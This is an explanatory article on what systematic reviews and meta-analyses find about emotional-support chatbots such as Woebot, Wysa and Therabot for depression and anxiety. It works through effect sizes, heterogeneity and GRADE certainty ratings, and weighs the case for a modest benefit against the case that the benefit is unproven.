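# Emotional support chatbots: what systematic reviews and meta-analyses find about their effectiveness

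## Emotional support chatbots and how their trials are pooled

An emotional support chatbot is a program that talks with users by text or voice to relieve emotional suffering. Researchers also call it a conversational agent. These programs descend from ELIZA, which the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s. ELIZA picked a keyword out of the user's message and turned it into a question, roughly as a psychotherapist might, and Weizenbaum was surprised that people found this comforting. Using chatbots this way is now common. In surveys gathered in *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, roughly 25% to 50% of people used language-model chatbots for their mental health, though some of the surveys covered only people who already used such chatbots.

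Dozens of systematic reviews have now gathered the trials that test whether conversations with these chatbots help. A systematic review tries to find every study on a question, using a method fixed in advance. Many include a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the separate results into one estimate. In *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*, Tieu, Agyapong-Opoku and Agyapong (2026) examined 14 such reviews and found signs of a short-term benefit, most consistently for depression. The reviews' findings on anxiety conflicted, even where the reviews drew on many of the same trials.

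### The chatbots in the trials

Chatbots differ most in how they produce replies. A rule-based chatbot follows a decision tree written by its designers. A retrieval-based chatbot interprets the user's message, often with some machine learning, and selects a reply from a prewritten set. Both are scripted, meaning that a person wrote every sentence the user sees. A generative chatbot composes new replies, now usually with a large language model. According to *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots*, a structured framework helps keep the intervention effective but limits what the program can interpret and often makes it harder for the user to form a bond with it.

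Woebot is the best-known scripted chatbot. It appeared on Facebook Messenger in 2017, and Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile ran its first trial that year, reported in *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults* (2017). Woebot began each conversation by asking what the user was doing and how they felt. It then used a short video or a word game to teach an idea from cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), a treatment in which people learn to notice distorted thoughts and change unhelpful habits. The conversations followed a decision tree, with language processing used at certain points to choose the next branch. The introduction users saw on the first day compared the bot to a "choose your own adventure self-help book".

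Tess, from X2AI, drew on a wider range of therapies. Fulmer, Joerin and colleagues (2018) report in *Using Psychological Artificial Intelligence (Tess) to Relieve Symptoms of Depression and Anxiety* that Tess used prewritten statements, which mental health professionals had reviewed and matched to particular emotions and topics. After each exercise, Tess asked whether it had helped, and a user who liked a CBT exercise but disliked one on self-compassion would get more CBT. Wysa, an app from Touchkin, also mixes CBT with other self-help methods, and a scientific advisory board approves its content, according to *An Empathy-Driven, Conversational Artificial Intelligence Agent (Wysa) for Digital Mental Well-Being*.

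Therabot is the main example of a generative emotional support chatbot. A laboratory at Dartmouth College has been developing it since 2019, training it on material that reflects good practice in psychotherapy. It holds open-ended conversations. Its first trial, with 106 users and 104 controls, had favorable results, reported in 2025. According to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026), Therabot was still in beta testing as of July 2026, and further trials were finishing or about to start.

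Woebot's maker announced that it would retire the app on June 30, 2025, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025). X2AI is no longer in business. Wysa is still available but now combines generative AI with a fixed framework, according to *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health*. A good part of the evidence therefore concerns older programs that nobody can use today in the form researchers tested.

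Reviewers also disagree about how to classify particular chatbots. Tieu and colleagues found that one review classified Woebot as "retrieval-based" and another as "AI-driven", while its creators describe it as a decision tree, which sounds closer to rule-based. These inconsistent labels affect any comparison between types of chatbot.

Most trials test scripted programs. *Systematic review and meta analysis of chatbots* (Sohn, Ha and colleagues, 2026) counted 31 trials of retrieval-based chatbots and 8 of generative ones, and half of the generative trials dated from 2025. The content is mostly structured too. Of the 32 trials pooled in *Conversational Agent Interventions for Mental Health Problems* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2023), 17 used CBT, and most of the rest used some other named therapy. Several programs did not mainly target mood. Sohn and colleagues' depression analysis includes a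 coach for people with insomnia, a diabetes self-management assistant and a chatbot meant to improve smiling and speech in Parkinson's disease. These were included because their trials also gave participants a depression questionnaire.

Trials of open-ended emotional support are rare. One tested Emohaa, a Chinese system that paired a rule-based CBT bot with a second bot for free conversation about feelings. Another enrolled 657 young adults, including controls, to test a companion bot from Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. This may be changing with generative chatbots. In the review *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools*, nine studies drew explicitly on CBT and 14 named no guiding theory. But *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (Psychiatric News, 2025) quotes Therabot's developers as writing that companion chatbots "are not trained or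 evaluated for treating clinical-level mental health symptoms". A finding about a two-week CBT course delivered by chat may not apply to a companion app.

### What the trials measure, and against what

Nearly all the trials measure distress by questionnaire. Distress here covers depressive symptoms, anxiety, stress and general unhappiness, each with its own scales. Trials usually measure depression with the PHQ-9, on which people rate how often nine symptoms have troubled them over the past two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), for a total of 0 to 27. The GAD-7 rates seven anxiety symptoms in the same way, for a total of 0 to 21. On the GAD-7, scores of 5, 10 and 15 mark the start of mild, moderate and severe anxiety. On the PHQ-9, scores of 5, 10, 15 and 20 mark the start of mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe depression. Fulmer, Joerin and colleagues (2026) gave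 these thresholds in their *Correction* to the Tess paper, which had misstated the ones for anxiety. In Sohn and colleagues' review, 23 of the 39 trials used the PHQ-9 and 21 used the GAD-7. The others used more than a dozen different instruments.

Symptom scores can fall even if a chatbot doesn't help, because people tend to sign up when they feel worst, and many would have felt better a month later anyway. A randomized controlled trial (RCT) accounts for this by randomly assigning people to the chatbot or a comparison condition. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so natural recovery should be the same in both, and researchers measure the difference between them.

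The meaning of that difference depends on what the comparison group received. In a passive control, people go on a waitlist or only fill in the questionnaires. An information control gives them something to read. Woebot's first trial used a government e-book on depression in college students, and Fulmer and colleagues copied that design for Tess. An active control is another interactive or therapeutic intervention, such as a therapist or a different chatbot. He and colleagues also counted ordinary care as an active control. Of their 32 trials, 14 used passive controls, 8 used information controls and 10 used active ones. Therabot's trial, which Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau describe in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, used a waitlist. Beating a waitlist shows that a chatbot is better than waiting, but not that it is better than a leaflet.

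### How reviewers gather the trials

The recent review by Sohn and colleagues illustrates the standard sequence. The reviewers first registered a protocol in PROSPERO, a public database of planned reviews. A protocol states which people, interventions, comparisons, outcomes and study designs a review will include. Registering it makes it harder for reviewers to change the question unnoticed after seeing the results. This protocol allowed any population and any comparison group, but only RCTs that tested chatbots and measured depressive or anxiety symptoms on a validated scale.

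The team searched five databases for work published from January 2017 onward and repeated the search in October 2025, which added 13 trials. The searches returned 14,020 records, and removing duplicates left 6,652. Two reviewers independently screened the titles and abstracts, with a third to settle disagreements. They read 265 papers in full and kept 35, then found four more through reference lists and citations, for a total of 39 trials.

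The reviewers extracted the means and standard deviations for each group, the sample size, and details of the chatbot and participants from each trial. When a paper reported more than one analysis, they used the intention-to-treat result, which counts everyone randomly assigned to a group, including those who stopped using the chatbot. They then rated each trial's risk of bias with RoB 2, Cochrane's tool for judging how much a trial's design could distort its result.

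Reviewers then pool the results and check for missing studies. Small trials with unremarkable results may never be published, so an excess of small trials with large effects is a warning sign that some are missing. Some teams also use GRADE to rate the certainty of the whole body of evidence, from high to very low. Tieu and colleagues report on a review of eight trials in Asia that rated the certainty as very low for both depression and anxiety.

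### The size of an effect in one trial

Trials that use different questionnaires need a common unit before anyone can average them. The usual one is Hedges g, which expresses the difference between the groups in standard deviations:

g = J × (mean of control group − mean of chatbot group) / SD

Here SD is the pooled standard deviation of the two groups:

SD = √{ [(n₁ − 1)SD₁² + (n₂ − 1)SD₂²] / (n₁ + n₂ − 2) }

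The factor J = 1 − 3 / [4(n₁ + n₂) − 9] removes a slight upward bias in small samples. Lower scores mean fewer symptoms, so when the chatbot group's mean is subtracted from the control group's, a positive g favors the chatbot. Reviewers differ in which scores they use in the formula. Sohn and colleagues used scores at the end of treatment, while He and colleagues used the change in scores since the start.

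In an invented trial with 50 people in each group, the chatbot group averages 10.5 on the PHQ-9 at the end and the control group 12.0, with a standard deviation of 5 in both. The difference is 1.5 points, or 0.30 standard deviations. Multiplying by J, which is 0.992 here, gives a g of about 0.30.

The next step is to ask how far chance alone could have moved that figure. The standard error of g is approximately

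SE = √[ (n₁ + n₂)/(n₁n₂) + g²/(2(n₁ + n₂)) ]

which comes to 0.20. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about −0.09 to 0.69. In PHQ-9 points, the trial is compatible with a chatbot that leaves people half a point worse off and with one that leaves them almost three and a half points better off. It cannot distinguish a useless program from a rather good one.

If the true effect is 0.30, a trial with 50 people per group will reach statistical significance only about one time in three. It would need around 175 per group to have the conventional 80% chance. The 38 trials in Sohn and colleagues' depression analysis average fewer than 200 people each across all groups, and eight enrolled fewer than 50.

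In London, researchers offered Wysa to patients waiting for talking therapy on the National Health Service. They screened 2,161 patients, randomized 76 and lost track of 30. According to *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent*, the average change in depression was 2.62 points with Wysa and 2.59 without, with standard deviations between 3.8 and 6.6 points. The averages were nearly identical, but with so few people left, the trial could easily have missed a modest effect.

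An average effect of around 0.3 standard deviations recurs in this literature. Its size in PHQ-9 points depends on how widely scores vary. With a standard deviation of 5, it is 1.5 points. In Woebot's first trial, the baseline standard deviations were 5.2 and 6.7, which would make it 1.6 to 2 points. The scale's severity bands are about five points wide, so the average user moves less than half a band further than the average control participant.

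The effect size g can also be expressed as the probability that a randomly chosen chatbot user has a better score than a randomly chosen control. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, this probability is Φ(g/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For g = 0.30 it is about 58%, compared with 50% if the chatbot did nothing. The two groups therefore overlap heavily, and nobody could tell from one person's score which group they had been in.

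### Combining the trials

Pooling trials reduces the influence of chance. Combining ten trials identical to the invented one, each with a g of 0.30, would shrink the standard error from 0.20 to 0.06 and narrow the confidence interval to roughly 0.18 to 0.42, well above zero.

Results differ between trials, and reviewers must decide how to account for this. A fixed-effect model assumes that every trial estimates the same true effect and that the results differ only by chance. Each trial gets a weight of 1/v, where v is its squared standard error, so big trials have the most influence. A random-effects model assumes that the true effect varies between trials because the chatbots, participants and controls vary. Reviewers estimate the variance of the true effects, τ² (tau squared), and give each trial a weight of 1/(v + τ²). In either model, the pooled effect is the weighted average of the trials'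 g values.

Adding the same τ² to every trial evens out the weights. Five invented trials show by how much:

| Trial | People per group | g | v | Fixed-effect weight | Random-effects weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 6% | 13% |
| B | 50 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 12% | 18% |
| C | 50 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 12% | 18% |
| D | 100 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 24% | 23% |
| E | 200 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 47% | 27% |

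The fixed-effect average is 0.16. The random-effects average is 0.27 because it gives more weight to the small trials, which have the larger effects. If those trials are also of lower quality, the random-effects average is no improvement on the fixed-effect one.

The usual measure of disagreement starts from Q, the sum of each trial's squared distance from the fixed-effect average, multiplied by its fixed-effect weight. If chance were the only source of variation, Q would on average equal the number of trials, k, minus one. I² is the share of Q in excess of that:

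I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q

In the example, Q is 11.2 and k − 1 is 4, so I² is 64%. A common way of estimating τ² from Q gives 0.049, so the true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.22.

I² is the proportion of the variation between trial results that chance does not explain, so it does not measure how far apart the effects are. If each of the five trials had ten times as many people and the same g, the effects would be no more spread out, but I² would rise to 96% because chance would explain so little of the spread. He and colleagues used random effects when I² exceeded 50% or the test on Q was significant, and fixed effects otherwise. Sohn and colleagues used random effects throughout, which seems safer for interventions this varied.

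The simplest method gives the random-effects average in the example a 95% confidence interval of 0.02 to 0.52. Sohn and colleagues used a more cautious method, the Hartung-Knapp adjustment, which allows for the difficulty of estimating τ² from a limited number of trials. For the same five trials, it gives an interval of −0.10 to 0.64, which includes zero, so the result is no longer statistically significant.

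Either interval concerns only the average. Someone about to offer a chatbot in a new setting needs the range in which the true effect there would probably fall, and that is the prediction interval:

pooled g ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

SE is now the standard error of the pooled average, 0.13 in the example, and t comes from the t distribution, usually with k − 2 degrees of freedom. For five trials, t is 3.18 and the interval runs from −0.54 to 1.08. Much of that width, but not all, comes from having only five trials. More trials would make the estimate of the average more precise, but they would not remove the differences between settings.

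He and colleagues found an average short-term effect on depressive symptoms of 0.29, with an I² of 43%. Sohn and colleagues found a similar average of 0.31, with a confidence interval of 0.17 to 0.46, but their I² was 85%, meaning that results varied between trials far more than chance would explain. If Sohn and colleagues' trials are treated as roughly equal in size, their published figures imply a τ of about 0.4 and a prediction interval from around −0.5 to 1.1. This is a rough estimate, but the interval is wide enough that a clinic adopting a new chatbot could not count on getting the average benefit, or any benefit.

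## The case that chatbots reduce distress

Despite that uncertainty, most reviewers who have pooled these trials conclude that chatbots reduce depressive symptoms, at least in the short term. They usually add that many people in distress get no treatment, and that even a modest effect may be worth having from a program that costs little and is available at any hour.

In 2023, He and colleagues found an average effect of 0.33 on general distress, close to their 0.29 for depressive symptoms. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of AI-based conversational agents for promoting mental health* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reported a larger effect on psychological distress, 0.70. By a common convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Li and colleagues had only 13 trials of distress, and their confidence interval of 0.18 to 1.22 includes the lower figure from He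 and colleagues. When Li and colleagues repeated the analysis with each trial left out in turn, the average stayed between 0.53 and 0.79, so no single trial was responsible for the benefit.

### What the newer reviews found

Sohn and colleagues' review includes 39 trials, the most of any review discussed here, and counts 20 of them as additions to the earlier evidence. The trials took place in 15 countries and territories, most often the United States, China and Japan. The average effect on depression, 0.31, comes from 38 trials with 7,401 participants. The average effect on anxiety, 0.28 (confidence interval 0.05 to 0.51), comes from 34 trials with 7,621 participants. Both results are statistically significant even with the cautious Hartung-Knapp adjustment, though the anxiety result is barely so.

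*Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) has a narrower scope. It covers only chatbots that delivered CBT to adults who had at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety at the start of the trial. Gong, Yao and colleagues searched nine databases, three of them Chinese, up to February 2026 and found 29 trials. The average effect on depression was 0.55, nearly twice Sohn and colleagues' figure, and the average effect on anxiety was 0.26.

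Gong and colleagues think the larger depression effect probably comes from concentrating on CBT. Excluding people without symptoms is at least as good an explanation. Someone who starts with a PHQ-9 score of 3 has little room to improve, and Gong and colleagues criticize an earlier review for including such people. Either way, the higher figure applies more narrowly, to structured CBT programs for adults who already have symptoms.

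Lau, Ang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence–Based Psychotherapeutic Intervention on Psychological Outcomes*, found almost the same effect on depression, 0.54, across 26 of their 30 trials. Their search ended in February 2023, so the evidence is older than the publication date suggests. Their definition of a chatbot is also broad. Eleven of the 30 trials tested Deprexis, a rule-based online CBT program for depression that exchanges written text with the user. Excluding Deprexis, the average effect on depression was 0.42, with an interval of 0.09 to 0.74.

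The least favorable new result comes from *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions*, a 2026 review by Huang, Li and colleagues of 11 trials that measured depression with the PHQ-9. The average effect was 0.46, but the confidence interval ran from −0.10 to 1.02, so the effect was not statistically significant. The paper reports a P value of .01, but this interval implies a P value of about .10.

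Much of the width probably comes from one mistake. Huang and colleagues give Woebot's first trial an effect of 3.30 standard deviations. Given the spread of scores in that trial, this would be a difference of 17 to 22 points on a 27-point scale after two weeks of chatting. The calculation likely used standard errors instead of standard deviations. When they left the trial out, I² fell from 87% to 60% and the average still favored chatbots. Their result is therefore weak evidence in either direction, and they call the effectiveness of these chatbots uncertain.

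Two reviews from 2025 looked at young people. *Effectiveness of AI-Driven Conversational Agents in Improving Mental Health Among Young People* covers trials whose participants had an average age between 12 and 25. Its abstract gives an effect on depression of 0.61 "after adjustment for publication bias". The better figure to use is 0.50, the average across all ten depression trials. The average rose to 0.61 when the reviewers removed one unfavorable trial as an outlier. They then checked for missing trials and found nothing to adjust.

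Feng, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, reviewed trials of people aged 15 to 39, including many that other reviewers classify simply as adult trials. They found 31 trials, some about health behaviors such as smoking, and could pool 26. The average effect on overall mental distress was 0.35, and they also found benefits for depression, anxiety and stress separately.

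The table sets out the main results at the end of treatment.

| Review | Search to | Trials | Participants | Outcome | g | 95% interval | I² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sohn and colleagues | Oct 2025 | 38 | 7,401 | Depression | 0.31 | 0.17 to 0.46 | 85% |
| | | 34 | 7,621 | Anxiety | 0.28 | 0.05 to 0.51 | 94% |
| Gong and colleagues | Feb 2026 | 27 | 4,247 | Depression | 0.55 | 0.40 to 0.70 | 78% |
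| | | 25 | 4,158 | Anxiety | 0.26 | 0.14 to 0.37 | 57% |
| Huang and colleagues | May 2025 | 11 | 2,220 | Depression | 0.46 | −0.10 to 1.02 | 87% |
| Lau and colleagues | Feb 2023 | 26 | 4,349 | Depression | 0.54 | 0.29 to 0.79 | 85% |
| | | 17 | 2,922 | Anxiety | 0.24 | −0.02 to 0.50 | 78% |
| *Effectiveness of AI-Driven Conversational Agents in Improving Mental Health Among Young People* | Aug 2024 | 10 | 1,974 | Depression | 0.50 | 0.18 to 0.82 | 90% |
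| | | 10 | 1,974 | Anxiety | 0.42 | −0.04 to 0.87 | 87% |
| Feng and colleagues | Jan 2025 | 26 | 29,637 | Overall distress | 0.35 | 0.24 to 0.46 | – |
| | | – | 29,637 | Depression | 0.43 | 0.23 to 0.62 | – |
| | | – | 29,637 | Anxiety | 0.37 | 0.17 to 0.58 | – |

For the two reviews of young people, the participant numbers cover every trial in the review, including those that did not contribute to the outcome in that row. The anxiety average and interval for Lau and colleagues are calculated from their published prediction interval and test statistic. The I² of 90% for depression in the review of 12- to 25-year-olds looks like an error, because the Q reported beside it implies 77%.

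Two smaller analyses also found that chatbots reduce depression. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* reports an effect of 0.40 from ten trials. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, a review of university students, reports 0.41 from three comparisons with inactive or low-intensity controls. Their results for anxiety differ, with essentially no effect in the CBT review and an effect of 0.44 in the student review.

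### How much the agreement is worth

For depression, every average in the table favors chatbots, and only Huang and colleagues' interval includes zero. The teams worked in different countries, searched up to different dates and set different inclusion rules. For example, only some required the chatbots to use AI, and only some limited participants to people with symptoms. If chatbots had no effect and the trials were sound, results this consistent would be very unlikely.

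The reviews draw on overlapping trials, though. Ten of the 11 trials that Huang and colleagues pooled are also among Sohn and colleagues' 39, so when the two teams' averages point the same way, they have mostly counted the same people twice. Eight reviews with positive results are therefore much weaker evidence than eight positive reviews of separate trials would be.

Lau and colleagues' review is a better check because only 11 of its 30 trials appear in Sohn and colleagues' list. The rest are mainly Deprexis trials and small studies of lesser-known programs. Two largely different sets of trials have therefore both shown a benefit for depression, which is the best evidence of consistency in this literature and makes chance an unlikely explanation. This agreement does not rule out a bias shared by nearly all the trials, such as the effect of participants knowing which group they are in.

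The size of the benefit is much less settled than its direction. The average effects on depression in the table range from 0.31 to 0.55 standard deviations, or about one and a half to almost three points on a PHQ-9 with a standard deviation of 5.

### The access argument

The reviewers give similar reasons why a benefit of this size matters. Sohn and colleagues cite an estimate that 970 million people, one in eight, had a mental disorder in 2019. Services are too few, too far away or too expensive for many of them, and stigma keeps others from asking for help. A chatbot is available around the clock, lets people stay anonymous and has no waiting list.

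Feng and colleagues suggest that chatbots might suit young people in particular. Adolescents and young adults often avoid seeking help about sensitive subjects, such as abuse or drug use, and may find it easier to type about them to a program that will not judge them. They can also reread a written reply and answer when they are ready. The review of 12- to 25-year-olds cites estimates that half of mental disorders begin before age 14 and three quarters before 25, so a cheap intervention for mild symptoms might prevent something worse. The pooled results don't show whether it does, because a lower score after a few weeks doesn't mean that a disorder was prevented.

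The trials give some evidence that people will accept chatbots. In the trials that Gong and colleagues gathered, an average of 22% of participants dropped out, and only two of the 29 trials lost half or more. Overall satisfaction was 83% and 86% in two trials that reported it as a percentage. In the four trials that asked users whether they would recommend the chatbot, between 71% and 88% said they probably would. Huang and colleagues found no significant difference between chatbot and control groups in how many people completed the trial. Users complained about bugs, repetition and replies that missed the point, but most of them still finished.

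The access argument is also a reply to people who dismiss trials with waitlist controls. For someone who would otherwise get no treatment, no treatment is the relevant comparison, and it would be unfair to require a chatbot to match a therapist whom that person cannot see. Gong and colleagues accept that chatbot effects are somewhat smaller than those of face-to-face or internet-delivered CBT, but still consider them valuable for people who are reluctant to see a therapist.

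This reply is good, but it applies only to people who have no alternative. Someone who could read a self-help book or join an online CBT course does have one, and for them the waitlist comparison overstates what the chatbot adds. The trials also did not concentrate on the hard-to-reach people without care whom the access argument is about. Researchers have mostly tested chatbots on people who were easy to recruit. At least eight of the 39 trials in Sohn and colleagues' review recruited college or university students. One trial each came from Jordan, Malawi and Ukraine, and the participants in Malawi were health care workers.

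### What the reviewers recommend

He and colleagues called for wider use of conversational agents in mental health care. The later reviewers mostly recommend something more limited.

Sohn and colleagues describe chatbots as "bridge interventions" that widen access and complement more intensive treatment. They base this on the larger effects they found among people who already had symptoms, and they want programs adapted to the severity of those symptoms. Lau and colleagues recommend adding chatbots to usual treatment for depressive symptoms. The review of 12- to 25-year-olds supports using them in the early stages of depression but warns they may not be enough on their own for a depressive disorder. The student review warns against treating its results as evidence that chatbots are sufficient in a crisis.

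Gong and colleagues propose using chatbots in stepped care, a system in which patients start with the least intensive treatment likely to help and move to more intensive treatment if it fails. Chatbots would be a first step for people with mild to moderate symptoms, especially those who also have another condition or do not want to see a therapist. Gong and colleagues also say that chatbots should supplement standard care, not replace it, because the certainty of the evidence is low.

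The argument that chatbots widen access is strongest for people who have no other care, but most of the recommendations assume that other care exists, because they treat the chatbot as a bridge to it, a first step before it, or a supplement to it. For a person with no therapist or clinic, the chatbot would be the whole treatment, which several of these reviewers advise against. The reviewers don't resolve this conflict.

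Another problem with the recommendation to add chatbots to usual treatment is that few trials in Lau and colleagues' review tested the combination directly. One gave 98 people with depression psychotherapy either with or without Deprexis. Two small Italian trials added a chatbot to stress management training and CBT. In most of the others, the comparison group was on a waitlist or received reading material. A chatbot may help people who are already in treatment, but the average of 0.54 comes mostly from trials that didn't test this.

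### From a small average effect to deployment

An effect of 0.31 is usually slight for one person, but it could add up across a population. Suppose a health service has 10,000 people with depressive symptoms, and half of them would fall below some recovery threshold without help. If scores follow a bell curve, an average improvement of 0.31 standard deviations would raise that share from 50% to 62%. That is 1,200 more recoveries, which few services could achieve by hiring therapists at short notice. Using the ends of Sohn and colleagues' confidence interval, the increase would be between about 700 and 1,800.

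The small effect is not by itself a reason to reject chatbots. The weaker part of the argument is the assumption that a particular service would produce the average effect.

Gong and colleagues' prediction interval for depression runs from −0.13 to 1.23, the range in which the true effect in a new setting would probably lie. If effects across settings follow a bell curve, roughly 19 in 20 settings would see at least some benefit. The rougher estimate of spread for Sohn and colleagues' trials puts that share at nearly four in five. These are decent odds for a cheap intervention if the trials measured the effects accurately, but they are less reassuring for a service that wants to know whether its own program will be useful.

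Gong and colleagues removed five outliers from their 27 depression trials and got a prediction interval of 0.21 to 1.10, which no longer includes zero. They take this as a sign that effects would be more consistent in future settings. But they removed the trials whose results lay furthest from the rest, so the remaining results were bound to look more alike. A new clinic can't know in advance whether its own results will be an outlier.

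People may also use chatbots differently outside a trial, because trial participants have volunteered and researchers contact them to fill in questionnaires. Even so, participants in Gong and colleagues' trials used the chatbots on an average of about 13 days over four weeks, and the share who completed the program ranged from 2.8% to 94%. If a service offers an app to 10,000 people and most open it twice, the calculation above no longer holds. The London trial of Wysa for people waiting for therapy came close to the "bridge" Sohn and colleagues have in mind, but it was too small to show whether the app helped.

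The claim that chatbots are cheap is plausible, since another conversation costs a software company very little, but none of the pooled results in the table concerns cost. A health service would also have to pay for licenses, technical support and staff to respond when a user is at risk. The benefits would need to outweigh any harm, which most of the trials did not monitor systematically.

The pooled results give a service good reason to try a structured chatbot with adults who have mild or moderate depressive symptoms and would otherwise wait for care, as long as it measures their outcomes. They are a much weaker reason to recommend chatbots in general, because a service has to choose a specific program, and an average across dozens doesn't show which of them work. A service that chooses a program never tested in a trial is relying on that program's similarity to ones that have been.

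## The case that the benefit is unproven

Sceptics mostly accept that the pooled averages were calculated correctly. They object that many of the chatbot trials were small, short and open to bias, and that pooling trials does not remove these faults, even when the average is highly significant.

Tieu and colleagues saw signs of a short-term benefit in the 14 reviews they examined, but called the use of chatbots to improve symptoms "inconclusive". They give four main reasons. Many of the underlying trials had a high or unclear risk of bias. Reviews of largely the same trials contradicted each other. Most trials were short. The most common length was two to four weeks, and only 13 of the trials listed in the reviews lasted three months or more. Few trials compared chatbots with a therapist. The reviews listed traditional therapy as the control 13 times and a waitlist or no treatment 57 times,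 counting some trials more than once.

The risk of bias and the contradictory results cast doubt on whether chatbots reduce symptoms. The other two reasons don't, because a chatbot could relieve symptoms even if the relief were brief or weaker than a therapist's. Short trials leave open how long a benefit lasts, and the lack of comparisons with therapists leaves open whether a chatbot could replace one. Tieu and colleagues also did not formally appraise the quality of the 14 reviews, so their verdict depends on ratings that different teams made with different checklists.

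One of the 14 shows why sceptics distrust a run of positive results. In *Effectiveness of artificial intelligence chatbots on mental health & well-being*, a review of nine studies of college students, eight reported a significant improvement in at least one outcome. But the reviewers rated five of the nine as poor on a standard quality scale. A significant improvement in at least one outcome can also happen by chance. A trial that measures five unrelated outcomes has about a 12% chance of finding one even if the chatbot does nothing.

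### The early reviews

These doubts go back to the first reviews, which had few studies to draw on. *Conversational Agents in the Treatment of Mental Health Problems* (Gaffney, Mansell and Tai, 2019) covered 13 studies with a total of 1,200 participants. Only four were full-scale RCTs. The rest were pilots, feasibility studies and studies without random assignment. The programs ranged from text chatbots to a virtual reality coach for people afraid of heights. Gaffney and colleagues did not average the results because they judged that an average of such different studies would mean little.

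Distress fell in all 13 studies, which by itself shows little. In five of them, chatbot users improved significantly more than a group that received information or no treatment. One of the five, from Japan, was not randomized. Its control group was people who had wanted to take part but could not at the time, and the researchers excluded 236 of the 427 chatbot users because they had used the program on fewer than 15 days. People who keep using a program that long may well differ from people who don't, so the small advantage could have little to do with the chatbot.

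Three studies used active controls, and none showed that the chatbot was better. Two compared MYLO, a program that asks questions to help people think through a problem, with ELIZA, the chatbot from the 1960s. MYLO's users were more likely to feel that their problem was resolved, but distress fell in both groups, with no significant difference. The third added an animated agent to ordinary depression care. Its target was 52 participants, but it closed with 28 and did not test the difference between the groups. Gaffney and colleagues concluded that chatbots looked promising compared with information or no treatment, but that nobody yet knew whether they could substitute for other therapy.

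Abd-Alrazaq, Rababeh and colleagues (2020) were the first to pool results, in *Effectiveness and Safety of Using Chatbots to Improve Mental Health*. They found 12 studies, six of them RCTs, but could combine only four trials for depression. The average effect was 0.55, with a confidence interval of 0.23 to 0.87. For anxiety they had two trials, the first of Woebot and the first of Tess. GAD-7 scores were on average 1.38 points better with a chatbot, but the confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 5.5 points better. They judged all six RCTs to be at high risk of bias.

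Abd-Alrazaq and colleagues concluded that chatbots had potential but that the evidence was insufficient, partly because they judged the effect on depression too small to matter to patients. That judgment rests on a mix-up of units. They set the smallest worthwhile difference at half a standard deviation, converted it to 4.7 questionnaire points, and then compared the 4.7 with an effect of 0.55 standard deviations. By their original threshold of 0.5 standard deviations, the average effect was just large enough to matter, though the lower end of its confidence interval was not. The error does not affect their other reasons, which were the high risk of bias, the shortage of trials and the conflicting results.

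Sohn and colleagues pooled 38 trials of depression, compared with four in the review by Abd-Alrazaq and colleagues. However, reviewers' formal ratings of their confidence in the evidence have not risen correspondingly.

### How GRADE rates the evidence

Most of those formal ratings use GRADE. Reviewers rate each outcome separately, and evidence from RCTs starts at high certainty. They can lower it for five reasons:

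- risk of bias, when the design or conduct of the trials could have distorted the results;
- inconsistency, when results differ between trials for reasons nobody can explain;
- indirectness, when the people, programs or outcomes in the trials differ from those the review is asking about;
- imprecision, when the confidence interval is too wide to support a conclusion;
- publication bias, when trials with unwelcome results are probably missing.

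A serious problem lowers the certainty rating by one level and a very serious one lowers it by two, to a minimum of very low. *Efficacy of prescription-eligible digital health applications for depression and generalized anxiety disorder* (Schmitz, Frey and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definitions of the four levels. High certainty means that reviewers are very confident the true effect is close to the estimate. Moderate certainty means that the true effect is probably close to the estimate but could be substantially different. Low certainty means that it may be substantially different, and very low certainty means that it is likely to be.

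A statistically significant result can still get the lowest rating because a P value can't show whether the trials were sound. It measures how surprising the data would be if the trials were sound and the chatbot had no effect.

In the earlier example, ten identical trials with an effect of 0.30 gave a pooled confidence interval of roughly 0.18 to 0.42. If the true effect were 0.10 and something common to all ten trials, such as users' hopes for the app, added the other 0.20, that interval would exclude the true effect. Ten more trials with the same fault would narrow the interval around the same wrong number. This is the strongest part of the sceptical case, because the growing number of chatbot trials cannot settle the matter if the new ones share the weaknesses of the old.

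Huang and colleagues rated the evidence on depression very low. The rating started at high because all 11 trials were RCTs. They lowered it two levels for very serious inconsistency and another for imprecision, because the confidence interval was so wide. They also suspected publication bias, but the rating could go no lower. Risk of bias did not lower the rating, since they considered none of the trials to be at high risk.

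Some of the inconsistency came from the reviewers' mistaken figure for Woebot's first trial. Without that trial, they might have lowered the rating by one level for inconsistency instead of two. The rating would still be very low if the other two deductions stood, but this shows that a GRADE rating also reflects reviewers' mistakes.

The 2026 review by Leung, Lam and Chan covered eight trials in Asia. According to Tieu and colleagues, it found an average effect on depression of 0.46 (confidence interval 0.16 to 0.76, P = .002), so chance is an unlikely explanation. But only one trial had a low risk of bias, while four raised some concerns and three had a high risk. The certainty of the evidence was very low, which is the lowest rating and at least three levels below where RCTs start.

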